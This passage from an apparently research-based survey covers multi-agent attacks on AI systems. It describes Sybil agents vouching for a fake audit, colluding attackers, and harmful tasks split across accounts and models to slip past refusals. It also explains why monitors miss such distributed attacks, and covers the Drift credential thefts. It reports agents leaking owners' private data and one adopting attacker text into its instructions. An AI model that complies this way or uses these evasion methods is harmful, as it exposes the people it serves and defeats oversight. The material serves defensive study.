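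The independence of the runs is also doubtful. The 168 runs covered 24 different chats, and if the leak depended on some detail of one chat, an attacker who kept trying a different one might never succeed. A real attacker, though, would repeat whatever had worked. Every run also began with a fresh conversation, but a stateful defence could detect the repetition across conversations long before the 115th attempt if it could link them to one party.

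### What the experiment could not detect

*SwarmLeak* measures how well attackers jointly persuade one victim. That victim held all five fields, so the coalition had no scattered fragments to combine, and a single attacker could in principle get everything. Each run also stopped at the first leak, so if one attacker obtained a surname, the run ended before another could get the date of birth. The share of fields revealed therefore covers only one reply, and the coalition's lower shares on Nemotron and Qwen don't show that it would have obtained less than a single attacker if the runs had continued.

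The attackers had to stay within the facts of the scenario, so they could not invent an emergency or claim authority they lacked. This removed one of the main uses of an accomplice, which is to confirm a lie. Another is to hide a pattern of requests by splitting them among several attackers, but the chat was public and the victim saw every request.

The comparison slightly favours the lone attacker in another way. The lone attacker always uses the first attacker's identity, which in half the chats is the team leader everyone else reports to. The other three colluding attackers are the victim's equals. The study also covered only one kind of coalition, in which all members followed the same strategy with extended reasoning switched off. Four specialists with different tactics, or a coalition whose scheduler gave advice, might have done better.

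### Three identities that vouch for one another

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the kind of lie that *SwarmLeak* ruled out. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in this case an internal platform where more than 100 AI agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods.

In one test, an attacker carried out a small Sybil attack by registering three agents with official-sounding names. Each agent wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so if the victim tried to check the story with them, it was still asking the attacker.

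Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five of its real contacts and gave a summary, timestamps and message counts for each private conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A few refused, and one of them replied that several accounts making the same request did not prove they were authorized.

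Microsoft Research gives no success rate for this attack and did not repeat it with one identity. Another test on the same platform suggests that multiple identities were not always necessary. A single message asked an agent to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed data. The audit case shows that false corroboration can work, but not how much the second and third identities added.

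### How much does false agreement add?

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of attackers fixed and changed only whether they worked together. Two of five agents tried to steer the group to a wrong answer in mathematics, general knowledge or programming. When the two asserted falsehoods independently, they succeeded in 32% to 47% of tasks on average, depending on the model. When they endorsed each other's claims and questioned anyone who disagreed, they succeeded in 46% to 54%. Working together raised their success rate by about 6, 15 and 20 percentage points in the three models.

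Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) instead tested the effect of adding attackers in *Believed but Not Said*. They had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while some of them argued for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other agents what they believed. With no attacker, 0.6% ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

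So the first attacker caused most of the damage. The other two together added 15.7 points, but they also tripled the number of hostile messages, and the experiment had no common token budget, so repetition alone might explain the increase. Adding honest participants helped little. When one attacker faced a single honest agent, 45.6% of the honest agents adopted the false answer, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant.

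Both experiments concern false beliefs rather than leaks, but they are relevant to the audit case because the victims there released data after accepting a false story. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues more generally that extra identities can distort any process that treats the number of agents as evidence.

Tao and colleagues also built a defence. It maps which agents support or criticise one another, gives trap questions to suspicious groups, and cuts off the agents whose answers expose them. Its average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% across models and types of attack, about the same as an earlier tool that needs labelled training data. However, the attackers in this test coordinated only through the public discussion. With a private channel like the one in *SwarmLeak*, they could agree not to support one another too obviously.

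Microsoft Research recommends that agents not treat a claim as credible just because several peers repeat it, and that platforms check whether apparent witnesses are independent. Independence is hard to check because of the same registration problems that make Sybil attacks hard to exclude. Some resistance to attacks also spread between agents. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

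### Searching for software flaws

Additional agents might help more when attackers have a lot to search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using many agents to find security flaws in open-source software. In one, 45 agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. In the other, agents worked independently on assigned sections of the code.

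The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token when it counts only flaws in those directories. Counting only half of the 266 gives about 4.9 per million tokens, which is still somewhat more than 3.2, but there is only one total for each method, so this is weak evidence that coordination has an advantage.

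The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The independent agents found nine that the coordinated group missed, even though the group used about four times as many tokens. The coordinated agents could choose where to look, so they found easier targets, while the independent agents had to search assigned sections, which included code the group had passed over. A defender could use both methods. Anthropic expects coordinated agents to do better than independent ones in future, as agents specialise and build tools for each other, but this experiment doesn't yet show that they do when both methods use the same number of tokens.

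*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared a single agent with groups of agents on 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, counting a success only when the system demonstrated the flaw. The single agent succeeded in 50.8% of runs. Three agents that never communicated succeeded in 64.2%, but they cost about three times as much per run, and each confirmed finding cost $0.143, compared with $0.058 for the single agent. Three agents that voted on what to test succeeded in 45.8% of runs, and a group under a central planner succeeded in 36.7%.

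The best group in this study thus made three separate attempts, and the system kept the best result. Voting and planning could make results worse because they narrowed the search to one or two suspected flaws. The three attempts also overlapped heavily, probably because all three failed on the same hard programs. If each had an independent 50.8% chance of success on every program, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, far more than the observed 64.2%.

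### When numbers should help

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why splitting up a reasoning problem often brings no gain. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Processing information can't add knowledge about the answer, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is the mutual information used above to measure leaks along a chain of agents. In tests with equal limits on reasoning text, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it at every limit except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. The argument assumes that one agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. A group can catch up when a long or confusing context makes a single agent miss things.

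Whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with equal computing resources. Groups did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Persuading one victim in one chat looks more like the planning tasks, because each request has to respond to the victim's previous reply.

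The information argument no longer favours the single agent when access is divided. If one attacker can see only C₁ and another only C₂, together they know at least as much as either alone:

I(Y; C₁, C₂) ≥ I(Y; C₁).

In the two-of-three secret-sharing example, one share reveals none of the secret's 3.5 bits and two reveal all of them, so an attacker with only one share can't recover the secret, however many tokens it uses. *SwarmLeak* has no comparable limit, because its lone attacker could reach the agent that held everything.

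Extra agents also save time, which a token budget does not measure. If each conversation took ten minutes, one attacker would need about 19 hours to make 115 attempts in a row, while 115 agents could make them all in ten minutes for the same number of tokens. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that this lets real attackers do more before defenders respond. He adds that one agent can learn what to look for from another's discovery, and cites the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which agents used methods that others had shared.

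Groups of agents don't always manage to pool their information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Real coalitions may therefore do much worse than the single all-knowing attacker assumed in security models. But the shortfall comes from discussion and voting, so a coalition can avoid it by giving all its notes to one member.

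## Harmful requests split across conversations, accounts and models

A coalition that gives all its notes to one member can gather help with a harmful task from an AI model, as well as facts from somebody's records. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the harmful task into parts that look like ordinary work. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that leading AI agents often refuse harmful tasks presented whole but refuse less often when the same tasks arrive in pieces. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude agents split up their work this way.

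### Why separate checks cannot guarantee safety

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to answer questions about the payroll database that Ana and Ben used to work out the office manager's salary. The assistant is allowed to give totals but not any individual's pay, and it checks each answer before sending it.

Ben asks for the total salary of the 19 people other than the manager. This is harmless if he only needs the figure for a budget, but if he already has Ana's total for all 20, he can subtract to find the manager's salary. An assistant that sees only the question and answer has to treat both cases alike, however intelligent it is, because the text doesn't show what Ben already knows.

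### How much a set of answers gives away

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and can work it out from permitted outputs, so it can partly succeed.

Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly the attacker believes the correct answer before and after questioning the model:

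leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

Suppose Ben knows that the manager's salary falls into one of four bands and gives each a 25% chance. After several permitted answers, he is 90% sure of the right one. The leakage is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.7 bits. Multiplying by the final belief keeps small suspicions from counting as much as near-certainty. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores 2.9 bits and the second 0.03.

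The measure doesn't count growing confidence in a wrong answer as a leak. That suits a company worried about dangerous knowledge, but not a case like the anonymous survey, where a confident mistake exposes the wrong person.

In tests on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, a small model questioned a larger one protected by a filter. Splitting the questions extracted more information than a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusals. With a small Llama model as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.59 with splitting and 0.28 with the jailbreak, and splitting also triggered the filter less often. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

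Now suppose a company limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε. If S is the forbidden answer and A₁ to A_k are the model's k answers, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is at most

kε + I(A₂; A₁ | S) + … + I(A_k; A₁, …, A_{k−1} | S).

The terms after kε measure how much each answer reveals about the earlier ones to someone who already knows S. If they are zero, the limits add up, as privacy budgets do under basic composition, so ten answers that each leak at most 0.1 bits leak at most 1 bit in total.

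Those extra terms can be as large as the whole secret. In the two-of-three secret-sharing example, one share reveals nothing, so ε and kε are both zero. But anyone who knows the secret can calculate the second share from the first, which makes the extra term 3.5 bits, the same size as the secret. Checking each answer separately controls only ε, so the company has to know which other answers the same party has to control the extra terms.

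Even the limit on single answers makes a model less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. To meet the limit, t can be at most ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any question. If the worst question could leak 2 bits and ε is 0.1, t is 0.05, and an honest user gets a real answer one time in 20.

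They also prove that any mechanism that keeps to ε can only be so useful. Someone whose question has little to do with a forbidden one can still learn a great deal. The limit mainly affects people such as security engineers, whose legitimate questions overlap with forbidden ones.

### Combining models that each look safe

Companies usually test whether a new model could do serious harm by itself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that this misses the harm people can do by combining models. They paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that refused less but lacked skill, and gave the capable models only tasks they had no reason to refuse.

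One test was to write computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone, the largest gain of any pairing. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with help, and Llama 2 13B rose from 0% to 4%. The researchers used one model to write the 300 test cases and another to grade the results.

These models are long out of date, but the implication for safety testing still holds. Even if a company tests its model carefully before release, the risk can change months later when somebody else publishes a model that complements it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

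### What a defender has to remember

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation as a game with a fixed number of turns. A user sends prompts, and a defender answers or refuses each one without knowing whether the user's aim is harmful. A conversation is a mosaic if every prompt and answer is harmless alone but together they are harmful.

Their main theorem concerns an *ambiguous fragment*, a prompt with three properties:

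- After one series of earlier prompts, an honest user benefits only if the defender answers it.
- After another series, answering it completes a harm and refusing it prevents the harm.
- The prompt and every possible answer to it are harmless by themselves.

Suppose, for example, that a defender without memory answers Ben's question about the 19 people with probability p. The defender sees only the prompt, so p is the same for honest and malicious users. A malicious user who has made the necessary preparations succeeds with probability at least p. Perfect safety therefore requires p = 0, so the honest user never gets the answer.

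The theorem rules out combining perfect safety with any usefulness at that point, but it allows compromises, such as answering one time in ten. However, if the defender decides independently each time, an attacker who starts ten new conversations has a 65% chance of getting the answer.

A defender that remembers a fixed number of recent prompts has the same problem. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in the first prompt and last longer than the defender's memory. The first prompt is outside that memory by the final turn, so the two conversations look identical to the defender and the same argument applies. Ben could ask for the total for all 20 people on Monday, discuss other things all week, and ask for the total for the 19 on Friday. In the proof, the defender remembers only the user's prompts. If it could also reread its own answers, it could remember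 indefinitely by leaving notes in them.

### The watchman

The defender can keep a compact record instead of the whole conversation and update it at every turn. La Malfa and colleagues call this record a *watchman*. It has to distinguish any two histories if answering the current prompt is safe after one and unsafe after the other. The defender answers if the record shows that answering is safe and refuses otherwise.

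This defender never completes a harm. When it last answered a prompt instead of refusing, the record showed that answering was safe. Only refusals followed, so the finished conversation is harmless. The proof assumes that a conversation of only refusals does no harm.

Making the defender useful as well requires two more assumptions. When honest users with different histories reach the same record and prompt, one answer must help them all. Honest users must also never need an answer at a point where it could complete a harm. This second assumption is demanding, because an accountant may need the totals for both 20 and 19 people. The accountant's conversation would be identical to Ben's, so the firm couldn't tell the two apart even with a complete memory of it. It would have to refuse the accountant or check who is asking.

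An exact watchman may also need a very large number of states. If a harm requires m different fragments in any order, the watchman has to distinguish all 2^m subsets that the user might already have. If it confused two subsets, the user could then request the fragments missing from one of them, and the watchman couldn't tell whether this had completed the harm.

With 20 fragments, there are 1,048,576 possible states, but a list of 20 yes-or-no entries can record which one applies, so storage isn't the difficulty.

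Recognising which combinations are harmful can be much harder. If the watchman can only test one combination at a time, and the results follow no pattern, it may have to test every subset of what it remembers. With 20 remembered items, that again means about a million tests for one new prompt. However, if adding information never makes a harmful collection harmless, as is usually the case with knowledge, one accurate test of the entire collection is enough.

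A real watchman will sometimes treat an unsafe point as safe. If the probability of this mistake is at most δ on each turn, the chance of failure over N turns is at most Nδ. A 1% error rate allows up to a 50% chance of failure over 50 turns. That rate must hold for the worst history, not just the average one, because an attacker can look for histories that the watchman misjudges.

### Training attackers and defenders together

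La Malfa and colleagues also trained two small add-ons to the same underlying model by having one attack and the other defend. Another model judged the conversations. A defender could stop every attack by refusing everything, so the researchers also counted refusals of harmless requests.

The table gives results on prompts held back from training. The middle three columns show how often the attacker succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless requests the defender refused before and after training.

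| Model | Neither trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 0% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0% / 5.0% |

Training improved both roles on all three models, but Gemma's trained defender still failed almost half the time. The downside was greater on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of requests. Training the Qwen defender cut successful attacks there from 15.4% to 7.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma, successful attacks fell from 42.1% to 36.2% while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, a poor tradeoff for a service with mostly honest users.

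The watchman's guarantee does not apply to these defenders. The attacks that La Malfa and colleagues analysed also lasted only three turns, which a model can easily reread, so the experiment provides little evidence about remembering fragments over a long period.

### When a coalition equals one attacker

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that a coordinated coalition has exactly the same power as a single attacker. The proof makes these assumptions:

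- The members share an aim and can all see the conversation so far.
- They share a random signal, such as the result of a dice roll, which lets them coordinate choices made by chance.
- The defender sees all their prompts together, as one combined prompt, but not who wrote which part.

A single attacker and a coalition with a shared signal can produce the same conversations with the same probabilities, so any guarantee against one applies to the other. The single attacker can imitate any coalition by writing all the parts. The coalition can imitate any single attacker by using the signal to choose the whole combined prompt, after which each member sends one part. Members without a shared signal have fewer options because they must make their random choices separately, so a defender that is safe against one attacker is also safe against them.

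The result justifies the usual practice of treating a coalition as one attacker. It is also consistent with *SwarmLeak*, where four attackers in one public chat did no better than one. But the proposition concerns the best possible attack, while *SwarmLeak* measured how particular models performed.

### Requests that go to different companies

The proposition no longer applies if the coalition sends its requests to several defenders that don't share information. Suppose a payroll bureau and a pension provider both hold the firm's salaries, and each runs its own assistant. Ana asks the bureau for the total for 20 people, and Ben asks the pension provider for the total for 19 of them. The difference between the totals is the remaining person's salary. Even if each company monitored its own conversations perfectly, neither would find anything wrong.

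The proof about limited memory applies directly here, because the defender again cannot see the decisive prompt. This time the prompt is in another company's log rather than too old to see, so the pension provider sees the same thing whether or not Ana has asked her question.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a similar result for a single service whose attackers use accounts it can't connect. They distinguish a linkable group, meaning requests the service can link, from an access coalition, whose members pool the answers. In their example, three accounts each request one part of a task. In one version the users keep their answers to themselves, and in the other they combine them. The service receives identical requests from the same accounts at the same times, so any defence, including better analysis of the text, acts the same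 way in both versions.

A defence can still block requests without knowing who pools the answers, but it also blocks some honest users' requests. Sun and colleagues built 91 software tasks that models refuse when given whole. The tasks need 365 separate functions, and the researchers collected 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. They then calculated how well a defender would do if it understood every request perfectly.

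If honest users and attackers all arrive through new accounts, stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of honest requests. If honest users return through familiar accounts, that share falls to 0.8%, because a new account is then a warning sign. Most of this advantage disappears when attackers can retry. A defense that blocks at most 1% of honest requests lets attackers succeed 37% of the time if they can try each part twice, and 92% of the time if they can try it 16 times.

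### What monitors catch in practice

The simplest stateful defence follows a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors, which are separate models that read an agent's conversation as it unfolds. The test used about 6,200 transcripts, most of them written by a model.

To follow an attacker across accounts, a defence must link requests by something other than the account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations, whichever account they come from. Once a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account information.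 It learns to recognise requests that could serve the same harmful aim and compares each new request with earlier ones.

The table gives the published detection and false-alarm rates. They come from different tests, so only the paired rows for one conversation and for several accounts can be compared directly.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation: current message only | 78% of conversations | Up to 10% of conversations |
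| One conversation: everything so far | 96% of conversations | Up to 10% of conversations |
| Several accounts, 10 times as much harmless traffic: separate checks | 75.0% of campaigns | 2.7% of conversations |
| The same traffic: grouped conversations | 81.1–87.2% of campaigns | 2.4–3.1% of conversations |
| Several accounts, 100 times as much harmless traffic: separate checks | 55% of campaigns | 1.5% of conversations |
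| The same traffic: grouped conversations | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.5% of conversations |
| TwinGate, without account data | Over 76% of harmful aims | Under 0.2% of requests |

Memory helps in both paired comparisons, but a false-alarm rate of 10% is very high for a service with mostly honest users. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 96% of the harmful conversations but flags 10% of the rest, only about one in 100 of its alarms will be correct. Grouping has a lower false-alarm rate, but 1.5% of 27,200 harmless conversations is about 400 false alarms, compared with 272 harmful conversations. Brown and colleagues found that grouping's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

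The monitors in Pramod and colleagues' study also often raised alarms at the wrong time. An alarm is most useful between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the task. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm in that period in only half of the harmful conversations, and the one with the 96% detection rate did so in 17%. Most other first alarms came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. With most of the models tested, monitors designed to judge an agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step.

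Sun and colleagues set a harder test for defences against attackers with several accounts. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the functions the attackers wanted, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. Their versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' method blocked no attacks within those limits. The best of the eight practical defences let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On families of tasks that the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all succeeded with one retry.

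These results differ so much because the tests used different kinds of harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid attacks on security exercises among ordinary coding and web conversations, so the attack requests shared features that most of the other traffic lacked. Sun and colleagues matched every attack request with honest requests for the same function. Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two, but we don't know where because public data doesn't show who pools answers.

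They also tested a perfect record of which functions the service had released. One record for the whole service stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the honest requests for those functions. A separate record for each account blocked no honest requests but stopped no attacks, because the attackers kept opening new accounts. Database designers have long faced the same choice between one table for all users and one for each. A hypothetical defence with information about who pooled the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests, so better evidence about who is working together would help more than a better understanding of each request.

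### Linking accounts and sharing signals

Companies can get some of this evidence by verifying identities, checking payment details or charging for new accounts. Sun and colleagues recommend such measures, along with limits on what an agent can do with the answers, such as restricting its tools. But identity checks do little against several real people who cooperate.

Companies could also share signals with each other. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that each read one conversation, while both Brown and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested defences for a single service, so their detection rates don't show how well sharing between companies would work. The least intrusive option is a shared list of payment cards or other identifiers from accounts banned for misuse. It would catch only attackers who reuse them.

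At the other extreme, companies could merge their full histories. The payroll bureau and the pension provider would then see both Ana's and Ben's questions, but they would have to refuse or answer Ben without knowing whether the two had ever met. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the merged companies are one service with accounts it can't link. No arrangement between companies covers an open model that an attacker runs privately, like the weaker models in the pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, because no company logs its conversations.

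Merging histories also creates serious privacy risks. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", even when it covers only one service. Linking accounts is a form of record linkage, applied to all customers to find a few attackers. The same matching that links an attacker's two accounts can link someone's work account to the one they use to ask about an illness. When conversations are grouped by similarity, a model or a human reviewer may read someone's conversation only because strangers asked similar questions. A single break-in to a merged history would expose every company's users.

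Deleting conversations after 30 days reduces the damage from a break-in, but an attacker can wait until earlier requests have been deleted before sending more. La Malfa and colleagues proved that a fixed window like this is insufficient. A company could instead delete the text and keep only a watchman's record, which needs 20 yes-or-no entries for a harm with 20 fragments. This record would reveal much less about each user, but it works only for harms whose fragments the company has identified in advance.

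## The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

Keeping many companies' credentials in one place carries the same risk as merging their conversation histories. Drift, the software company Salesloft's AI chatbot for business websites, held credentials for its customers' other systems. In August 2025, thieves used credentials stolen from Drift to copy records from hundreds of companies, then searched the records for more credentials.

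People ran the attack, although Drift is an AI product. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) attributes it to a criminal group it calls UNC6395. The published investigations describe scripts and stolen credentials. Any other program with Drift's access would have been just as useful to the thieves.

### From program code to customers' tokens

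The intruders began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store program code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they had access from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the intruders had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens and copied secrets from its program settings. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the account.

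Program code can show how a company's systems fit together, and a secret stored with it may give access to one of them, but the code alone doesn't give access to customer records. The intruders next entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Salesloft's description of the breach doesn't explain how they got in, though the stolen secrets are a likely way.

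They obtained Drift's OAuth tokens there. When a customer connects Drift to another service, that service issues a token, which Drift uses instead of a password. Many of these tokens were for Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers and sales.

A single token opened one company's records by itself, unlike a single share in Shamir's scheme. The intruders gained from having so many, which makes Drift's store of tokens a case of cardinal aggregation, like the secret department's telephone directory. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 of them had confirmed an impact by early September.

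According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the incident did not result from a flaw in its core platform. Every request carried a valid token, so requests from one group of thieves looked like they came from hundreds of companies' own chatbots.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts of Salesforce records to 8–18 August. The most detailed account from a victim is by Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects and speeds up websites. Cloudflare used Drift on its own website.

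An intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next two days they learned how it organised its records, how many there were, and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they switched to a different server and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

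Most support cases contain contact details and messages about technical problems, which are of little use to a thief. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some had pasted them in while asking for help. A key may be useless to someone who doesn't know which system it gives access to. The thieves also had the rest of the support case, which includes the customer's name and often describes the system.

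Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. They judge that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials.

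On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruder tried to use an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests that the source could have been another Drift customer. If so, the thieves were testing one victim's secrets on another company's systems while they were still collecting data.

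### A possible second round

In November 2025, Salesforce reported unusual activity in connected applications made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Salesforce said the activity might have allowed access to some customers' records. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) notes that Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift thefts.

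ShinyHunters, an extortion group, told the news site BleepingComputer that secrets from the Drift thefts had helped it reach another 285 Salesforce systems through Gainsight, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*. If this is true, a secret from one company's records gave the group access to a second supplier connected to hundreds more companies, and at least one secret still worked about three months after the thefts.

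The group's figures are somewhat inconsistent. Daily Security Review's *ShinyHunters Claims 1.5 Billion Salesforce Records* reports the group's claim to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies through Drift. Adding the 285 from the other campaign gives 1,045, but the group put the total for both at "almost 1,000". The 760 is close to Google's estimate of potentially affected organisations. The 1.5 billion comes only from the group, although TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* repeats it as fact. KSL's *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal* describes an FBI warning from May 2026 that the group uses "real or exaggerated claims" to make victims pay.

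It is also not established that ShinyHunters carried out the Drift thefts. The FBI's alert treats the Drift thieves, UNC6395, as separate from UNC6040, a group that tricked employees over the telephone. Some of UNC6040's victims later received extortion emails in ShinyHunters' name. Neither the FBI nor Larsen and colleagues identify the Drift thieves as ShinyHunters. ShinyHunters may have stolen the data, obtained it from someone else or exaggerated what it had. Salesforce said the extortion attempts that followed in October 2025 related to "past or unsubstantiated incidents", which does not rule out that some involved genuine stolen data.

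### Gangs that shared credentials and victims

Better evidence of pooling comes from 2026. KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026), drawing partly on reporting by *Wired*, describes a group called TeamPCP that planted malicious code in widely used software. The group had collected valuable credentials but struggled to make money from them; its leader said it had earned only $20,000. Members of ShinyHunters and of Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, a merger of three gangs, briefly joined TeamPCP to use the credentials for extortion.

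Mandiant had infiltrated TeamPCP. A Mandiant researcher passed the stolen credentials to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which quickly cancelled them. The gangs blamed one another. ShinyHunters also used some of the credentials for its own extortion without giving TeamPCP a share.

Pluto Security disputes that ShinyHunters and TeamPCP were ever partners and describes ShinyHunters as a hostile group that tricked TeamPCP out of credentials. On either account, ShinyHunters obtained access that someone else had stolen. A credential works for anyone who has it, so victims were no safer if the two groups were enemies, and treating the gangs as one attacker would have been a sensible precaution.

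Other criminals appear to have shared victims. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) covers research by Okta, which provides login systems, on a crew that steals passwords using phone calls and fake login pages. From March to September 2026, the crew's victims appeared on ShinyHunters' website one to 28 days after the crew registered web addresses to target them. Okta infers a significant relationship, possibly an agreement, between the people who broke in and the people who published the data.

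Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP leaders in August 2026, and arrests of suspected ShinyHunters members or accomplices followed in the Netherlands, Jordan and the United States. According to an FBI official cited in MeriTalk's *FBI Announces Another Arrest in ShinyHunters Investigation*, the alleged Dutch leader and others had breached more than 140 organisations and collected at least $70 million since 2025. ShinyHunters denied any link to the Dutch suspect, according to CNA's *ShinyHunters website goes offline after FBI deadline expires* (2026). None of these reports connects a suspect to the Drift thefts.

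The ShinyHunters site went offline on 30 September. The group that Okta tracks kept registering web addresses, and on 16 November some of the organisations it had targeted appeared on a new site called Inception.

### Cancelling what the thieves had

On 20 August 2025, two days after the last theft in Google's timeline, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This stopped the stolen tokens from giving access to customers' records, but it could not undo the exports or disable the passwords and keys in the copied text. The owners of those credentials had to find and change them separately.

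The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially believed the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. Elastic, a software company whose Salesforce records were unaffected, found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way.

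Salesforce disconnected Drift on 27 August and Salesloft's other products the next day. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. A supplier that learns of one stolen token would do better to assume that the thieves have everything stored with it, and to cancel it all at once.

Salesloft also replaced the secrets it found in its code, added tools to keep new ones out, and blocked access to GitHub through personal tokens. These measures address the first stage of the breach, since without a usable secret the intruders might have left GitHub with only code.

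### Giving each token less access

Some companies that had used Drift had no working Drift token that a thief could use to reach their Salesforce records. Sophos (2025), a security company, used the chatbot without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and its connections in April 2025, four months before the exports.

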